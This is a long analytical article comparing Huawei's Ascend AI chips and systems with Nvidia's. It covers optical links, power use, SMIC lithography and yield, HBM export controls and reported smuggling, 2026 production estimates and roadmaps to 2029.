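Copper cables can carry high-speed signals only over short distances, so a system that fills many racks needs optical links. According to SemiAnalysis, CloudMatrix has 6,912 optical transceivers, plug-in modules that convert electrical signals to light and back. That is 18 for each Ascend chip, while the NVL72 needs none for the links inside its rack.

In 2022 Nvidia announced a system of 256 H100s that, like CloudMatrix, used optical links and two layers of switches. SemiAnalysis wrote that Nvidia never put it into production because it would have been too expensive, power-hungry and unreliable. CloudMatrix has 50% more chips.

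A system with this many parts will have frequent failures even if each part is reliable. If 1% of transceivers failed each year, a CloudMatrix would lose one about every five days. Huawei builds spare optical paths into the Atlas 950 and says a link can keep working when one of its lanes fails, which should turn many failures into slowdowns. Assembly is another risk. Nvidia had manufacturing trouble with its 72-chip Blackwell racks, and an Atlas 950 pod has 8,192 chips, over 100 times as many.

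For the Atlas 960E, Huawei plans to replace most of these modules with near-packaged optics, which convert signals to light beside the chips. According to Huawei (2026), 5,500 of the new units do the work of 48,000 conventional modules, save more than 550 kilowatts and double the time the system runs between faults. The two unit counts are consistent, since both sets of parts carry roughly 39,000 terabits a second. Huawei also claims 99.8% availability, which would mean about 17 hours of downtime a year.

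### Can China afford the power and the chips?

Huawei's defenders dismiss high power use more readily than any other drawback of its systems. SemiAnalysis argued in 2025 that China has "no power constraints, just silicon constraints", and that since 2011 it had added generating capacity equal to that of the whole US grid. The Next Platform guessed that the total cost of the two approaches might not differ much, because China buys more electricity while America buys denser, more efficient machines.

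A rough calculation supports them. To match CloudMatrix's 300 PFLOPS in FP16, Nvidia's racks would draw about 243 kW, 316 kW less than CloudMatrix. Over a year of continuous use, the difference comes to about 2.8 million kilowatt-hours, or some $220,000 at an assumed 8 cents each. If a 910C cost $10,000, the 384 chips would cost $3.8 million, so the extra electricity would cost about 6% of that each year. The difference is larger for models that run in FP4, where CloudMatrix uses more than four times as much energy per operation as Nvidia's racks.

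The Atlas 950 doesn't obviously improve on this. Huawei lists about 100 kW for a cabinet that does 58.8 PFLOPS in FP8, or 1.7 W per TFLOPS, leaving out the separate switch cabinets. The GB200 NVL72 needs about 0.4. (Huawei's figure may be closer to a maximum than to typical use, which would exaggerate the gap.)

Huawei's case rests on manufacturing as well as electricity. According to the Chinese state broadcaster CGTN (2025), Xu said in his September 2025 speech that supernodes and clusters would let the company meet China's long-term demand with the chipmaking processes available there. A company that can't legally buy an NVL72 must choose between a large Huawei system and smaller groups of weak chips on slower links. The large system is clearly better for a model that needs hundreds of chips.

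Joining chips into larger systems doesn't increase the supply of chips. CloudMatrix has 1.7 times the FP16 speed of an NVL72 but needs more than four times the area of logic silicon and 3.7 times the memory, both of which are scarcer in China than electricity. Each CloudMatrix that Huawei sells also leaves 384 fewer 910Cs for customers whose models would run just as well on a single server.

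## What holds Chinese chips back?

Chinese companies can design chips that rival the H100's peak compute, as Biren did with the BR100, but they struggle to manufacture them. Chinese factories print fewer transistors per square millimetre than TSMC and lose more of their large dies to defects. The chips also need high-bandwidth memory (HBM), which foreign makers have not been able to sell freely to China since the end of 2024. In 2026 the memory shortage limits Huawei's output more than anything else.

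### Transistor density

SMIC's best process in mass production, N+3, fits about 113 million transistors into a square millimetre, according to Epoch AI. TSMC's N3P, which Nvidia uses for Rubin, fits about 224 million, so Nvidia can put about twice as many transistors on a die of the same size. N+3 is still denser than the A100's 7 nm TSMC process, which analysts usually put at about 91 million.

These figures describe the densest circuits a process can print. Finished chips also contain on-chip memory and wiring, so the A100 averages only 66 million transistors per square millimetre and the H100 98 million. Huawei claims 155 million for its 2025 phone chip, so Epoch AI's figure for SMIC may be low, but Huawei's counting method might raise TSMC's figure too.

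Density explains only part of the gap in speed. Rubin does 17.5 times as many FP4 operations a second as the Ascend 950, for which Huawei announced 2 PFLOPS. Twice the density accounts for a factor of two, and if Rubin's two main dies are close to the maximum printable size, as Blackwell's are, their area accounts for roughly another two. That leaves a factor of more than four for clock speed, power, core design and the share of the die given to arithmetic. Some of that remainder also comes from the manufacturing process, because smaller transistors use less energy each time they switch, so more of them can run within the same power limit.

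SMIC's density is limited by its lithography machines, which shine light through a patterned plate, called a mask, onto a light-sensitive film on the silicon wafer. For a pattern of evenly spaced lines, the narrowest line that one exposure can print is

line width = *k* × wavelength ÷ numerical aperture.

The numerical aperture measures how wide a cone of light the lens can collect, and *k* depends on the process but cannot go below 0.25. The best deep-ultraviolet (DUV) machines use 193 nm light and have an aperture of 1.35, which gives a limit of about 36 nm. Extreme-ultraviolet (EUV) machines use 13.5 nm light and most have an aperture of 0.33, which gives a limit of about 10 nm. The finest wires on a 7 nm chip are about 20 nm wide, so EUV can print them in one exposure but DUV can't.

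Only one company, ASML of the Netherlands, sells EUV machines, and the Dutch government has not let it ship any to China, so SMIC has to use older DUV machines, which it has had little trouble getting. In the 2025 SemiAnalysis article *Huawei Ascend Production Ramp*, Patel, Kourabi and colleagues note that ASML is still allowed to sell China one DUV model that can make 7 nm-class chips, even to some SMIC sites. They add that Japan and the Netherlands often adopt new US equipment controls six months late or not at all, which gives Chinese factories time to order years' worth of tools.

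To print lines finer than 36 nm with DUV, a factory has to pattern the same layer more than once. It can divide the lines between two masks and print the second set in the gaps left by the first. Or it can print one set of lines, coat their sides with a thin film and remove the original lines. This leaves two narrow lines in place of each original, or four if the process is repeated.

Repeated patterning slows production and reduces the number of working dies. A layer that needs four exposures occupies a lithography machine for four times as long as one that needs a single exposure, so the factory needs more machines or makes fewer wafers. Each exposure must line up with the previous one to within a few nanometres. Every added step can introduce defects, and the losses compound. If 30 extra steps each ruined 1% of the dies, the factory would lose about a quarter of them.

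TSMC made its first 7 nm chips this way too, and then moved to EUV. SMIC can't follow, and Epoch AI expects it to get no further than a 5 nm-class process this decade. Chinese companies are developing their own EUV machines, but Epoch AI doubts they will be ready before 2030.

Huawei's founder, Ren Zhengfei, has been more optimistic. In February 2025 he told President Xi Jinping that he was leading a network of more than 2,000 companies that aimed for over 70% self-sufficiency across the chip supply chain by 2028, according to CSIS's *DeepSeek, Huawei, Export Controls, and the Future of the U.S.-China AI Race*. But China could reach that target and still lack EUV machines, and lacking one type of machine can hold back the whole process.

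### Yield

Yield is the share of dies on a wafer that work. A speck of dust or a misprint can ruin the die it lands on, and a large die is more likely to be hit than a small one. If defects land at random, with an average of *D* per square millimetre, the share of dies of area *A* that have none is

yield = e^(−*D* × *A*).

Epoch AI assumes that 70% of dies work for the Kirin 9020, a Huawei phone chip of 137 square millimetres. That implies about one defect for every 384 square millimetres. At that rate, an 800-square-millimetre die would have 2.1 defects on average, and only 12% of such dies would have none. The table applies the same defect rate to Huawei's AI chips.

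| Die | Area | Average defects | Yield | Wafer area used per working die |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kirin 9020 phone chip | 137 mm² | 0.4 | 70% | 200 mm² |
| Ascend 950 logic die | about 400 mm² | 1.0 | 35% | 1,130 mm² |
| Ascend 910C logic die | about 665 mm² | 1.7 | 18% | 3,760 mm² |
| Die near the maximum size | 800 mm² | 2.1 | 12% | 6,420 mm² |

The 950 and the 910C each have two logic dies. A manufacturer can test dies before joining them, to avoid joining a good die to a bad one. Ignoring waste at the wafer's edge, a standard 300 mm wafer would supply about 31 Ascend 950s or 9 Ascend 910Cs. The top 950 has only 73% of the 910C's TPP, but a wafer of 950s would have about 2.4 times the total TPP of a wafer of 910Cs. This gave Huawei good reason to accept a slower chip if SMIC was going to make it.

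The size of the small dies' advantage depends on the assumed 70% yield for the phone chip. If that yield were 90%, a wafer of 950s would have only about 1.5 times the TPP of a wafer of 910Cs. Binning also helps larger dies. If half of each die consisted of cores that Huawei could switch off when faulty, the yield at the original defect rate would be 59% for the 950's dies and 42% for the 910C's, and a wafer of 950s would have 1.7 times the TPP of a wafer of 910Cs.

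### The dies that TSMC made

Huawei could use large dies in the 910C partly because it didn't depend on SMIC to make them. US rules barred TSMC from making advanced AI chips for Huawei, but Huawei bought about $500 million of 7 nm wafers from TSMC in 2024 through Sophgo, which Epoch AI describes as a shell company. Patel and colleagues estimate that Huawei received more than 2.9 million Ascend dies this way. The 910B uses one of these dies and the 910C uses two.

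The two estimates are consistent. If TSMC charged about $10,000 a wafer, $500 million would have bought 50,000 wafers, or 58 working dies per wafer. A wafer has room for about 80 dies of 665 square millimetres, so TSMC's yield would have been a little over 70%. At the defect rate in the table above, each wafer would have produced only 14 working dies.

This supply was large enough for Huawei to build all the Ascends it shipped in 2024 and 2025 without any dies from SMIC, as McGuire thought possible. Patel and colleagues put those shipments at 507,000 in 2024, mostly 910Bs, and 805,000 in 2025, including 653,000 910Cs. Together those chips needed about 2 million dies, or about 2.5 million if a fifth were lost in packaging.

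Patel and colleagues count dies from both TSMC and SMIC in Huawei's shipments, and in September 2025 they expected the stock of TSMC dies to last up to nine more months. A teardown cited by Epoch AI found TSMC logic dies and South Korean memory in the 910C, but this finding covers only the units examined.

In either case, the 910C is a poor measure of what China can manufacture. It shows that Huawei's engineers can design a chip with about three quarters of an H100's FP16 speed if they have TSMC's 7 nm process and memory from Samsung or SK Hynix. The 950, which relies much more on SMIC, is a better measure, and its FP8 speed is about half the H100's. The same caution applies to the CloudMatrix 384 system. Patel and colleagues believe, without giving proof, that TSMC also made its network switches, which Huawei ordered through shell companies.

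Huawei can't easily buy more chips from TSMC. After investigators found TSMC's chips in Huawei products in 2024, the US government ordered TSMC to stop shipping AI chips to China, according to the South Korean broadcaster SBS (*한국산 HBM 빼돌리는 중국 업자 "이건 애국"…수법은?*).

### High-bandwidth memory

HBM is hard to make because its dies are stacked. The manufacturer grinds each die very thin, drills thousands of tiny vertical holes through it, fills them with metal to carry signals, and bonds the dies together. One bad layer or joint can spoil the stack. If each layer succeeded 95% of the time, 66% of eight-layer stacks would work but only 54% of twelve-layer stacks. SBS reports that Samsung and SK Hynix together have more than 80% of the world HBM market.

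On 2 December 2024 the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) announced controls on exports of HBM to China, with full compliance due by the end of the month. The rule requires a licence for HBM sold on its own if its bandwidth exceeds 2 GB/s per square millimetre, according to TechRadar's *Smugglers are reportedly soldering top-tier HBM onto deliberately useless processors*. That threshold covers HBM2e, although Patel and colleagues describe the controls as covering anything more advanced than HBM2e. Each HBM2e stack in the 80 GB A100 supplies about 400 GB/s from roughly 110 square millimetres, or 3.7 GB/s per square millimetre.

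The announcement set off a rush to buy. Patel and colleagues estimate that Samsung delivered 11.4 million stacks to China, 7 million of them in the month before enforcement. Other suppliers brought the total to about 13 million, enough for about 1.6 million 910Cs at eight stacks each.

Epoch AI calculated how much of that stockpile Huawei had left at the start of 2026:

1. Thirteen million stacks of 16 GB hold 208 million GB. Epoch AI assumes that Huawei got 80% of this, or about 166 million GB.
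2. Huawei had since built about 300,000 910Bs with 64 GB each and 610,000 910Cs with 128 GB each, which hold 97 million GB. Epoch AI assumes that one package in five failed, so Huawei used about 122 million GB.
3. The remaining 45 million GB would fill about 280,000 working 910Cs at the same failure rate.

Epoch AI adds another 150,000 910Cs to allow for memory smuggled in 2025, and expects Huawei to use up the stockpile during 2026. Huawei couldn't use this older memory in the 950DT, whose four stacks must each hold 24 GB and run about twice as fast.

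Epoch AI acknowledges that the smuggling estimate is the weakest part of its calculation. The estimate starts from the published revenues of two Samsung distributors that analysts suspect of diverting HBM. Epoch AI assumes that any revenue above the usual level came from smuggled memory sold at $15 per GB, and that 80% of that memory went to Huawei. Patel and colleagues, who had publicised the suspected scheme, wrote in September 2025 that the distributors' revenues had returned to normal and that this route had probably closed.

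Smugglers seem to have found other ways to get Korean HBM into China. In November 2026 the technology publication The Information reported that they were mounting it beside cheap server processors so that export rules treat the package as a low-end processor. Technicians in China melt the solder, remove the memory and throw the processor away. According to SBS, which summarised the report, many stacks warp or crack during removal. SK Hynix told SBS that it complies with export rules and has not supplied Huawei since the 2020 US restrictions.

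A broker quoted in the report said that an HBM3e stack now cost about $4,000 in China, up from a few hundred dollars a year earlier. The earlier price is consistent with Epoch AI's $15 per GB, or $360 for a 24 GB stack. At $4,000 a stack, the four in a 950DT would cost $16,000, most of the $20,000 that Epoch AI assumes for the whole chip. At such prices, a given amount of suspicious revenue in 2026 could also represent much less memory than in 2025.

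Huawei has told some customers to find their own high-bandwidth memory (HBM), Stan (2026) wrote in *HBM smuggling* for The Next Web, citing The Information.

CXMT is China's main domestic source of HBM. Epoch AI cites a SemiAnalysis estimate that CXMT used 5,000 wafers a month for HBM at the end of 2025 and will use 30,000 at the end of 2026. Epoch AI assumes that Huawei gets 75% of this output and all of the much smaller output of XMC, another Chinese memory maker. It also assumes that a wafer takes five months to become a finished Ascend, so most of the new capacity won't contribute to chips finished in 2026. Under these assumptions, Huawei gets enough memory for about 240,000 units of the 96 GB 950DT.

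Patel and colleagues reached a similar figure a year earlier. They expected CXMT to make about 2 million stacks in 2026, enough for 250,000 to 300,000 910Cs. At 16 GB a stack, that is about 32 million GB. Epoch AI's 240,000 chips need 23 million GB, about 72% of that. Both estimates rely on SemiAnalysis for CXMT's capacity, so their agreement is less reassuring than it looks.

Huawei is also designing HBM itself. unwire.hk's *華為自研 HBM 登 ISSCC 2027 昇騰 960DT 標稱頻寬高於 B300* (2026) reported that the draft programme of a leading chip conference listed a Huawei design whose connection is twice as wide as standard HBM4's. Huawei has not said who would make it, at what yield, or whether anyone could mass-produce it. Huawei's next chip, the 960DT, will reportedly still use a good deal of Korean memory.

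### Is memory really the bottleneck?

One reason to think memory is the main limit is that Huawei needs little logic capacity. At the low yields in the table above, the 1.07 million Ascend 950s and 430,000 910Cs that Epoch AI expects Huawei to make in 2026 would take about 80,000 wafers, or 6,700 a month. Patel and colleagues estimate that SMIC can process 60,000 wafers a month in 2026 on its 7 nm and better processes. Huawei has also spent more than $9 billion on equipment for its own factories. Patel and colleagues add that Beijing asked Washington in trade talks to relax limits on HBM but not on lithography.

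Industry statements suggest that logic is scarce too. 虎嗅网 reported in October 2026 that Yu Chengdong, a senior Huawei executive, had said China's advanced factories can't supply enough chips for both phones and AI. In December, Reuters reported in *Tencent, Alibaba, and ByteDance shift Nvidia budgets to domestic chips*, published by The Straits Times, that SMIC had faced limits on expanding. Either SMIC has less capacity than Patel and colleagues think, or phones and other chips take most of it. Any shortage of logic seems likely to get worse, because TSMC has suspended some advanced orders from Chinese designers, according to the same report, and they will look for capacity at home.

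Memory still looks like the tighter limit for Huawei in 2026. Epoch AI estimates that Nvidia has 73 times as much usable HBM as Huawei gets from Chinese suppliers, and that Nvidia's chips deliver 2.7 times as much compute for each GB. Together, these estimates imply that Nvidia can produce almost 200 times as much compute as Huawei could with Chinese HBM alone. The real gap is much smaller because Huawei also has stockpiled and smuggled memory, as well as the 950PR, which probably doesn't use HBM.

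### How many chips Huawei makes

Epoch AI estimates that in 2026 Huawei will make 1.5 million Ascend chips, equivalent to 0.88 million H100s in compute, and Nvidia will make 5.9 million chips, equivalent to 23 million H100s. Nvidia would produce about 26 times as much compute because it would make four times as many chips, each with 6.6 times the compute on average.

| Chip | Number in 2026 | H100-equivalents each | Total H100-equivalents | Memory source assumed by Epoch AI |
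|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ascend 950PR | 750,000 | 0.51 | 380,000 | Chinese, probably not HBM |
| Ascend 910C | 430,000 | 0.76 | 330,000 | stockpiled and smuggled HBM |
| Ascend 950DT | 240,000 | 0.51 | 120,000 | Chinese HBM |
| Ascend 950DT | 80,000 | 0.51 | 40,000 | smuggled HBM |

More than a third of this compute comes from 910Cs, which have foreign memory and probably many TSMC dies. For jobs that run in FP8, where a 910C equals only 0.38 of an H100, Huawei's total falls to about 0.7 million, or 3% of Nvidia's. By memory bandwidth, Huawei's total is about 5% of Nvidia's.

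xAI's Colossus, the largest AI data centre operating in December 2025, had the equivalent of about 275,000 H200s, according to McGuire. Huawei's whole output for 2026 would fill about three data centres of that size.

McGuire, writing for the Council on Foreign Relations, modelled two cases. In the median case, Huawei makes 400,000 Ascends in 2025 and a million in 2026, split equally between 910Cs and 950s. The high case doubles both numbers. He assumes Nvidia's output grows by 50% a year from 4.5 million chips in 2025, and each new chip makes up 20% of its production in the first year and 80% in the second. The next table compares the forecasts for 2026. The H100-equivalents for McGuire and for Patel and colleagues use Epoch AI's conversion rates.

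| Forecast for 2026 | Ascend chips | H100-equivalents | Nvidia chips | Huawei's compute as a share of Nvidia's |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Patel and colleagues, Chinese HBM only | 250,000–300,000 | 0.2 million | – | – |
| McGuire, median | 1 million | 0.6 million | 6.75 million | 2% |
| Epoch AI | 1.5 million | 0.88 million | 5.9 million | under 4% |
| McGuire, high | 2 million | 1.3 million | 6.75 million | 4% |

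McGuire's high case, which he presented as aggressive, proved about right for 2025. He assumed 800,000 Ascends that year, four times the US government's estimate. Epoch AI also puts the number at 800,000, SemiAnalysis at 805,000, and IDC, which counts cards delivered in China, at 812,000. The high case slightly overstates Huawei's compute in 2025 because it treats every chip as a 910C, and about a fifth were probably weaker.

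He also credits SemiAnalysis with an estimate of 200,000 to 300,000 finished chips for 2025. But *Huawei Ascend Production Ramp* forecasts a similar number for 2026 if Huawei has only Chinese HBM.

Patel and colleagues predicted that Huawei would make fewer Ascends in 2026 than in 2025 unless it got more foreign memory. Epoch AI's estimate for 2026 is 1.5 million, up from 2025, but only 750,000 of those chips use high-bandwidth memory (HBM), slightly fewer than the year before. All of the growth comes from the 950PR, which uses slower memory. Patel and colleagues had dismissed such memory as unsuitable for leading models and didn't allow for a large market in chips that only process prompts.

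Epoch AI's estimate also matches a Wall Street Journal report that Huawei expected to ship 1.5 million Ascends in 2026, but the two may not be independent, since Epoch AI takes its number for the 950PR from a press report of Huawei's plans. Epoch AI calls its estimate uncertain, but even at the extremes of its range, Huawei's compute is at most 6% of Nvidia's.

Nvidia sells most of its chips outside China, so these shares make Chinese customers look more dependent on it than they are. Even so, Nvidia delivered about 2.2 million cards in China in 2025, according to IDC, more than all the Chinese designers combined. Huawei would have to replace many of those cards as well as meet new demand.

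Huawei's Eric Xu said in the autumn of 2026 that Ascend production was far from meeting demand in China, and urged suppliers to work faster and make more, 虎嗅网 reported. Quoted prices for the Ascend 950DT had risen by 20 to 50% in two months, and those for the 950PR by about a third since the start of the year, mainly because high-bandwidth memory (HBM) had become more expensive.

Demand rose again in November, when the United States tightened its limits on Chinese companies renting Nvidia chips abroad. Tencent, Alibaba and ByteDance are moving part of their 2027 Nvidia budgets to Chinese chips, The Straits Times reported. Tencent had planned to spend at least 30 billion yuan on Nvidia chips and is considering moving as much as half of its budget for Nvidia hardware and rentals. In early December, UDN reported that some companies that had turned to Huawei's 950DT in the previous two months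 would have to wait about a year, until the second half of 2027. Huawei plans to have released the chip's successor, the 960DT, by then.

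## Is the gap widening or narrowing?

At the end of 2026, Nvidia's lead in peak compute is growing because Rubin is arriving while Huawei's newest chip is still the Ascend 950. The lead should shrink by about half in early 2027 if Huawei delivers the Ascend 960DT on time. The best-known forecasts, which put the lead at about seventeen times in 2027, were based on an older Huawei schedule and on Nvidia plans that have since changed.

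### What the two companies plan

On 17 September 2026 David Wang, one of Huawei's rotating chairmen, said the company would launch the 960DT in the first quarter of 2027 and the 960PR in the third, according to AsiaOne's *China's Huawei sets 2027 launch for new AI chips* (2026). A year earlier, Xu had scheduled the 960 series for the fourth quarter of 2027, so the 960DT is now due three quarters sooner. The table gives the speeds in PFLOPS.

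| Chip | Due | FP8 | FP4 | Memory | Memory bandwidth | Basis |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ascend 950DT | late 2026 | 1 | 2 | 144 GB | 4 TB/s | announced |
| Ascend 960DT | first quarter of 2027 | 2 | 4 | 288 GB | 9.6 TB/s | announced |
| Ascend 960PR | third quarter of 2027 | 2 | 8 | 192 GB | 2.4 TB/s | announced |
| Ascend 970 | 2028 | 3.6 | 14 | 288 GB | 14.4 TB/s | announced |
| Ascend 980 | 2029 | 7.2 | 28 | 384 GB | 38.4 TB/s | announced, preliminary |
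| Rubin | second half of 2026 | – | 35 | 288 GB | 22 TB/s | announced, first systems shipping |
| Rubin Ultra | 2027 or 2028 | – | 38 | 256 GB | 31 TB/s | outside estimate |

Huawei also changed the chips themselves. The 960PR's FP4 speed is double what the company announced in 2025. The 970's FP4 speed rose from 8 PFLOPS to 14, while its FP8 speed fell from 4 to 3.6. The higher FP4 speeds don't help customers whose models need FP8. FP4 on these chips is about four times as fast as FP8, rather than the usual two times. That is possible because a multiplier for numbers half as long needs only about a quarter of the circuitry. Tom's Hardware thinks Huawei substantially reworked the 960PR's low-precision arithmetic.

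The specifications of Rubin Ultra, Nvidia's next chip after Rubin, are unsettled. Epoch AI expects it to have between one and two times Rubin's FP4 speed, and the table shows its median estimates. The chip was first reported to have 1 TB of memory, but Nvidia is reportedly considering versions with as little as 192 GB because memory is scarce. The densest Rubin Ultra racks are also now reportedly delayed to 2028. Feynman, the next generation, is due in 2028 on TSMC's 1.6 nm process, with stacked logic dies.

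Huawei's dates had not moved again by early December, when TecnoAndroid still listed the 960DT for the first quarter of 2027. There is some reason to doubt that date, because the Atlas 950 SuperPoD, which uses the 950DT, may be late. Xu had promised the SuperPoD for the fourth quarter of 2026, but in November UA.News' *Huawei unveils architecture for up to 1 million AI chips* reported that Huawei expected to begin deliveries no later than early 2027.

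Memory is another reason to expect few 960DTs at first. The 950DTs that Epoch AI expects Huawei to make in 2026 need about 31 million GB, enough for only about 107,000 of the 960DT. The 960DT would also have a third less FP8 compute per gigabyte than the 96 GB version of the 950DT. Huawei could ship the 960DT with less memory than announced, as it did with the 950DT.

### Two forecasts of about seventeen times

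In December 2025 McGuire wrote that Nvidia's best chip would have seventeen times the TPP of Huawei's by the second half of 2027. He compared the best chip each company sold, or planned to sell, in each period. The ratio fits a comparison of Rubin, whose 50 PFLOPS inference figure gives a TPP of 200,000, with the Ascend 910C, which has a TPP of 12,000. The 910C would still have the highest TPP of any Huawei chip until the 960, which McGuire expected in late 2027.

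Epoch AI's 2026 forecast of a 17.5-fold gap by 2027 comes from dividing Rubin's training figure of 35 PFLOPS by the 2 PFLOPS of Huawei's 950. The forecasts use different speeds for Rubin and different Huawei chips, so their agreement is mostly a coincidence. Epoch AI also worked from the schedule that put Huawei's 960 system in late 2027.

McGuire had given a higher number that autumn in an interview, ChinaTalk's *AI Hardware Net Assessment*. He said Nvidia's chip of the third quarter of 2027 would be 26 times as fast as the Huawei chip released that year. Huawei's 960 was due to reach 4 PFLOPS in FP4, which implies 104 PFLOPS for the Nvidia chip, close to the roughly 100 Nvidia then planned for Rubin Ultra. Epoch AI's median estimate for Rubin Ultra is now 38 PFLOPS.

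The next table shows how Nvidia's lead would develop on current plans, using announced speeds and Rubin's training figure.

| Period | Nvidia's best chip | Huawei's best chip | Nvidia's lead in FP4 | Nvidia's lead in TPP |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| End of 2025 | B300 | 910C | 18 | 4.5 |
| Mid-2026 | B300 | 950PR in FP4, 910C in TPP | 6.8 | 4.5 |
| End of 2026 | Rubin | 950 in FP4, 910C in TPP | 17.5 | 11.6 |
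| From the first quarter of 2027 | Rubin | 960DT | 8.75 | 8.75 |
| From the third quarter of 2027 | Rubin | 960PR | 4.4 | 4.4 |

On this schedule, the lead peaks at 17.5 for a few months. The FP4 lead was just as large at the end of 2025 because the 910C lacks FP4. The TPP lead more than doubles in 2026, then returns to about its starting level.

The 4.4 ratio is the least certain number in the table, and it applies only to FP4. If Rubin runs FP8 at half its FP4 speed, as Blackwell does, it is 8.75 times as fast as both versions of the 960 in FP8. Tom's Hardware describes the 960PR's 8 PFLOPS as an inference speed, and comparing it with Rubin's 50 PFLOPS for inference would give a ratio of 6.25. If Rubin Ultra ships in 2027 with double Rubin's speed, the top of Epoch AI's range, then in FP4 it would be 8.75 times as fast as the 960PR and 17.5 times as fast as the 960DT.

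### The lag in years

Epoch AI also forecast that Huawei's chips would trail Nvidia's by three to four years until at least 2030. So far, this forecast has been more accurate than the 17.5 figure.

A lag can be converted into a ratio. Nvidia's TPP rose 8.8-fold in the four years from the H100 to Rubin, or about 1.72-fold a year, so

Nvidia's lead ≈ 1.72^(lag in years).

If Nvidia's chips improved at a steady rate, a three-year lag would mean a lead of about 5 times, a four-year lag would mean about 9 times, and a lead of 17.5 times would mean a lag of more than five years. Epoch AI's forecasts of the lead and the lag are compatible only because Nvidia improves in jumps. The lead is far above its average just after Nvidia releases a new generation, and it shrinks when Huawei releases its own.

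Epoch AI based its estimate of the lag partly on the Ascend 970, which it expected to be the first Huawei chip to come close to the B200's peak, four years after the B200 shipped in late 2024. Under the new roadmap, the 960PR would reach 80% of the B200's FP4 speed in the third quarter of 2027, less than three years after the B200 shipped. In FP8, though, the 970 would have only 72% of the B200's speed, and Huawei wouldn't pass the B200 until the 980 in 2029. The 980 would still be a fifth slower in FP4 than Rubin, a 2026 chip. So the planned lag is roughly three years in FP4 and more than four in FP8.

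Huawei's FP8 progress is slow. At 2 PFLOPS of FP8, the 960DT would be the first Ascend to match the H100, nearly five years after Nvidia launched that chip in March 2022. McGuire had predicted that this would take until the end of 2027. A slower grade of the 960DT could still fall short of the H100, just as the first 950PR product was slower than Huawei had announced.

The lag is shorter in memory. The 960DT's bandwidth of 9.6 TB/s is a fifth more than the B200's, which puts it about two years behind Nvidia, and its 288 GB capacity equals Rubin's. In 2025, Nvidia's B300 had 2.5 times the bandwidth of the 910C. That ratio rises to 5.5 with Rubin and the 950DT, and would fall to 2.3 with Rubin and the 960DT.

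### The case that China is catching up

In July 2025 Blablová and Rahman found that Chinese hardware was closing the gap. The difference in FP16 computing speed had shrunk from roughly tenfold in 2018 to threefold between the 910C and Nvidia's B200. FP16 suits a comparison across those years, but it favours the 910C over the B200.

The starting year matters even more. Blablová and Rahman's list of leading chips has Huawei's first Ascend 910 at 256 TFLOPS in 2019, about twice the 125 of Nvidia's best chip at the time, the V100. Huawei then trailed the A100 by a factor of 1.2 in 2020, the H100 by 2.6 in 2022 with the 910B, and the B200 by 3 in 2024. China therefore closed the tenfold gap with a single chip, which TSMC made. The gap in FP16 has widened since, except for Biren's BR100, which never reached volume production.

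Blablová and Rahman also found that memory bandwidth on Chinese chips had grown by about 24% a year since 2017, against 13% elsewhere, and thought the two sides could reach parity in the next generation. In that generation, Huawei's 950DT has 4 TB/s and Nvidia's Rubin has 22 TB/s. The 13% probably reflects a broad range of chips, because bandwidth on Nvidia's flagships grew by about 31% a year, from 0.9 TB/s in 2017 to 8 TB/s in 2025. Blablová and Rahman warned that export controls on memory could prevent parity, and concluded overall that China would stay at least one generation behind.

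Ren Zhengfei, Huawei's founder, told the *People's Daily* in June 2025 that the company's single chips were a generation behind American ones. This was close to true in FP16, where the 910C had three quarters of the speed of the H100, which was one generation behind Blackwell. In FP8 the gap was larger than a generation, since the 910C had 38% of the H100's speed. A generation is also shorter than it used to be, because Nvidia now releases new chips every year instead of every two.

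Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, said in 2025 that China was "right behind us" and later that it was "nanoseconds behind". ChinaTalk's host, Jordan Schneider, called the later remark patently false, and McGuire agreed. McGuire argued that Huang had a reason to exaggerate, because Washington had begun to tie what Nvidia could sell in China to the quality of Chinese chips. Huang offered no measure to support his claim, and none of the single-chip measures discussed here supports it.

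### The gap in use

A more careful argument for narrowing concerns whole systems. Charlie Chan of Morgan Stanley wrote that the "effective gap is narrowing" through packaging, rack design, optical links and better software, according to The Straits Times' *Huawei speeds up launch of new AI chip to take on Nvidia*. DeepSeek's production data partly supports this. An Ascend 950DT does about a third as much decode work as a B200 at equal speed per user, despite having only about a fifth of its arithmetic speed. But Nvidia can also use nearly all of the techniques Chan lists.

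Chinese accelerators are most likely to make lasting gains on Nvidia's through software. Epoch AI describes a possible feedback loop in which Chinese developers, short of Nvidia chips, use Huawei's Ascend chips heavily, find bottlenecks, and help Huawei fix them in its software and next designs. Yeniçağ's *DeepSeek ve Huawei yapay zeka çip tasarımında güçlerini birleştiriyor* reported, citing industry sources, that DeepSeek is already helping to design future Ascend chips.

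The 960DT could bring a larger jump. According to TecnoAndroid, the most optimistic analysts expect it to generate more than 17,000 tokens a second in decode, 2.5 times the 950DT's roughly 6,800. That would nearly match a B200, which reaches 17,900 with 64 users. The analysts are in effect assuming that decode speed will rise about as much as memory bandwidth, which grows 2.4-fold. Their projection is probably too high, because the 960DT does arithmetic only twice as fast as the 950DT and its links to other chips are just 10% faster.

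Huawei has also begun to release some of the missing figures for its large systems. UA.News reported that Xu told the Associated Press bandwidth between racks could reach 800 GB/s, compared with 200 GB/s for an Nvidia system. Epoch AI puts the bandwidth out of the rack at 100 GB/s in each direction per Blackwell chip, so Xu was evidently counting both directions. His 800 GB/s would then mean 400 GB/s each way, about half of what a 950DT can send. Huawei still hasn't published the bisection bandwidth needed to check his claim.

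### Chips on sale and chips made

For a buyer in China, the relevant comparison is with the chips Nvidia can sell there. Blackwell is not directly available, according to The Straits Times. In December 2025 the Trump administration agreed to let Nvidia export the H200, which has the same FP8 speed that Huawei promises for the 960DT but half the memory bandwidth and capacity. By that comparison, the gap on paper closes in early 2027, if a buyer can get a 960DT.

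Xu says Huawei estimates that Ascend already outsells Nvidia in China, but he admits that each Ascend chip is weaker, according to Kiến Thức's *Chip AI Ascend của Huawei vượt qua Nvidia tại Trung Quốc*. He gave no sales figures. Sales in China are also weak evidence of progress in chipmaking, since export rules and Chinese policy affect them as much as quality does.

Supply remains tight even for the 950DT. Huawei says it is deploying a cluster of 256,000 cards built from Atlas 950 systems (*Huawei Pioneers a New Computing Architecture for the AI Era*, press release, LiveNews.co.nz, 2026). DeepSeek plans to use at least 160,000 of the 950DT in a data centre in Inner Mongolia. The two projects total at least 416,000 chips, more than the 320,000 that Epoch AI expects Huawei to make in 2026. Liao Heng, chief scientist of Huawei's chip subsidiary HiSilicon, said in a question session that such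 clusters are for training models of 10 to 40 trillion parameters, and that he expects six or seven Chinese laboratories to attempt this within two years (*Huawei designs computing system linking one million artificial intelligence processors*, Vietnam Investment Review, 2026).

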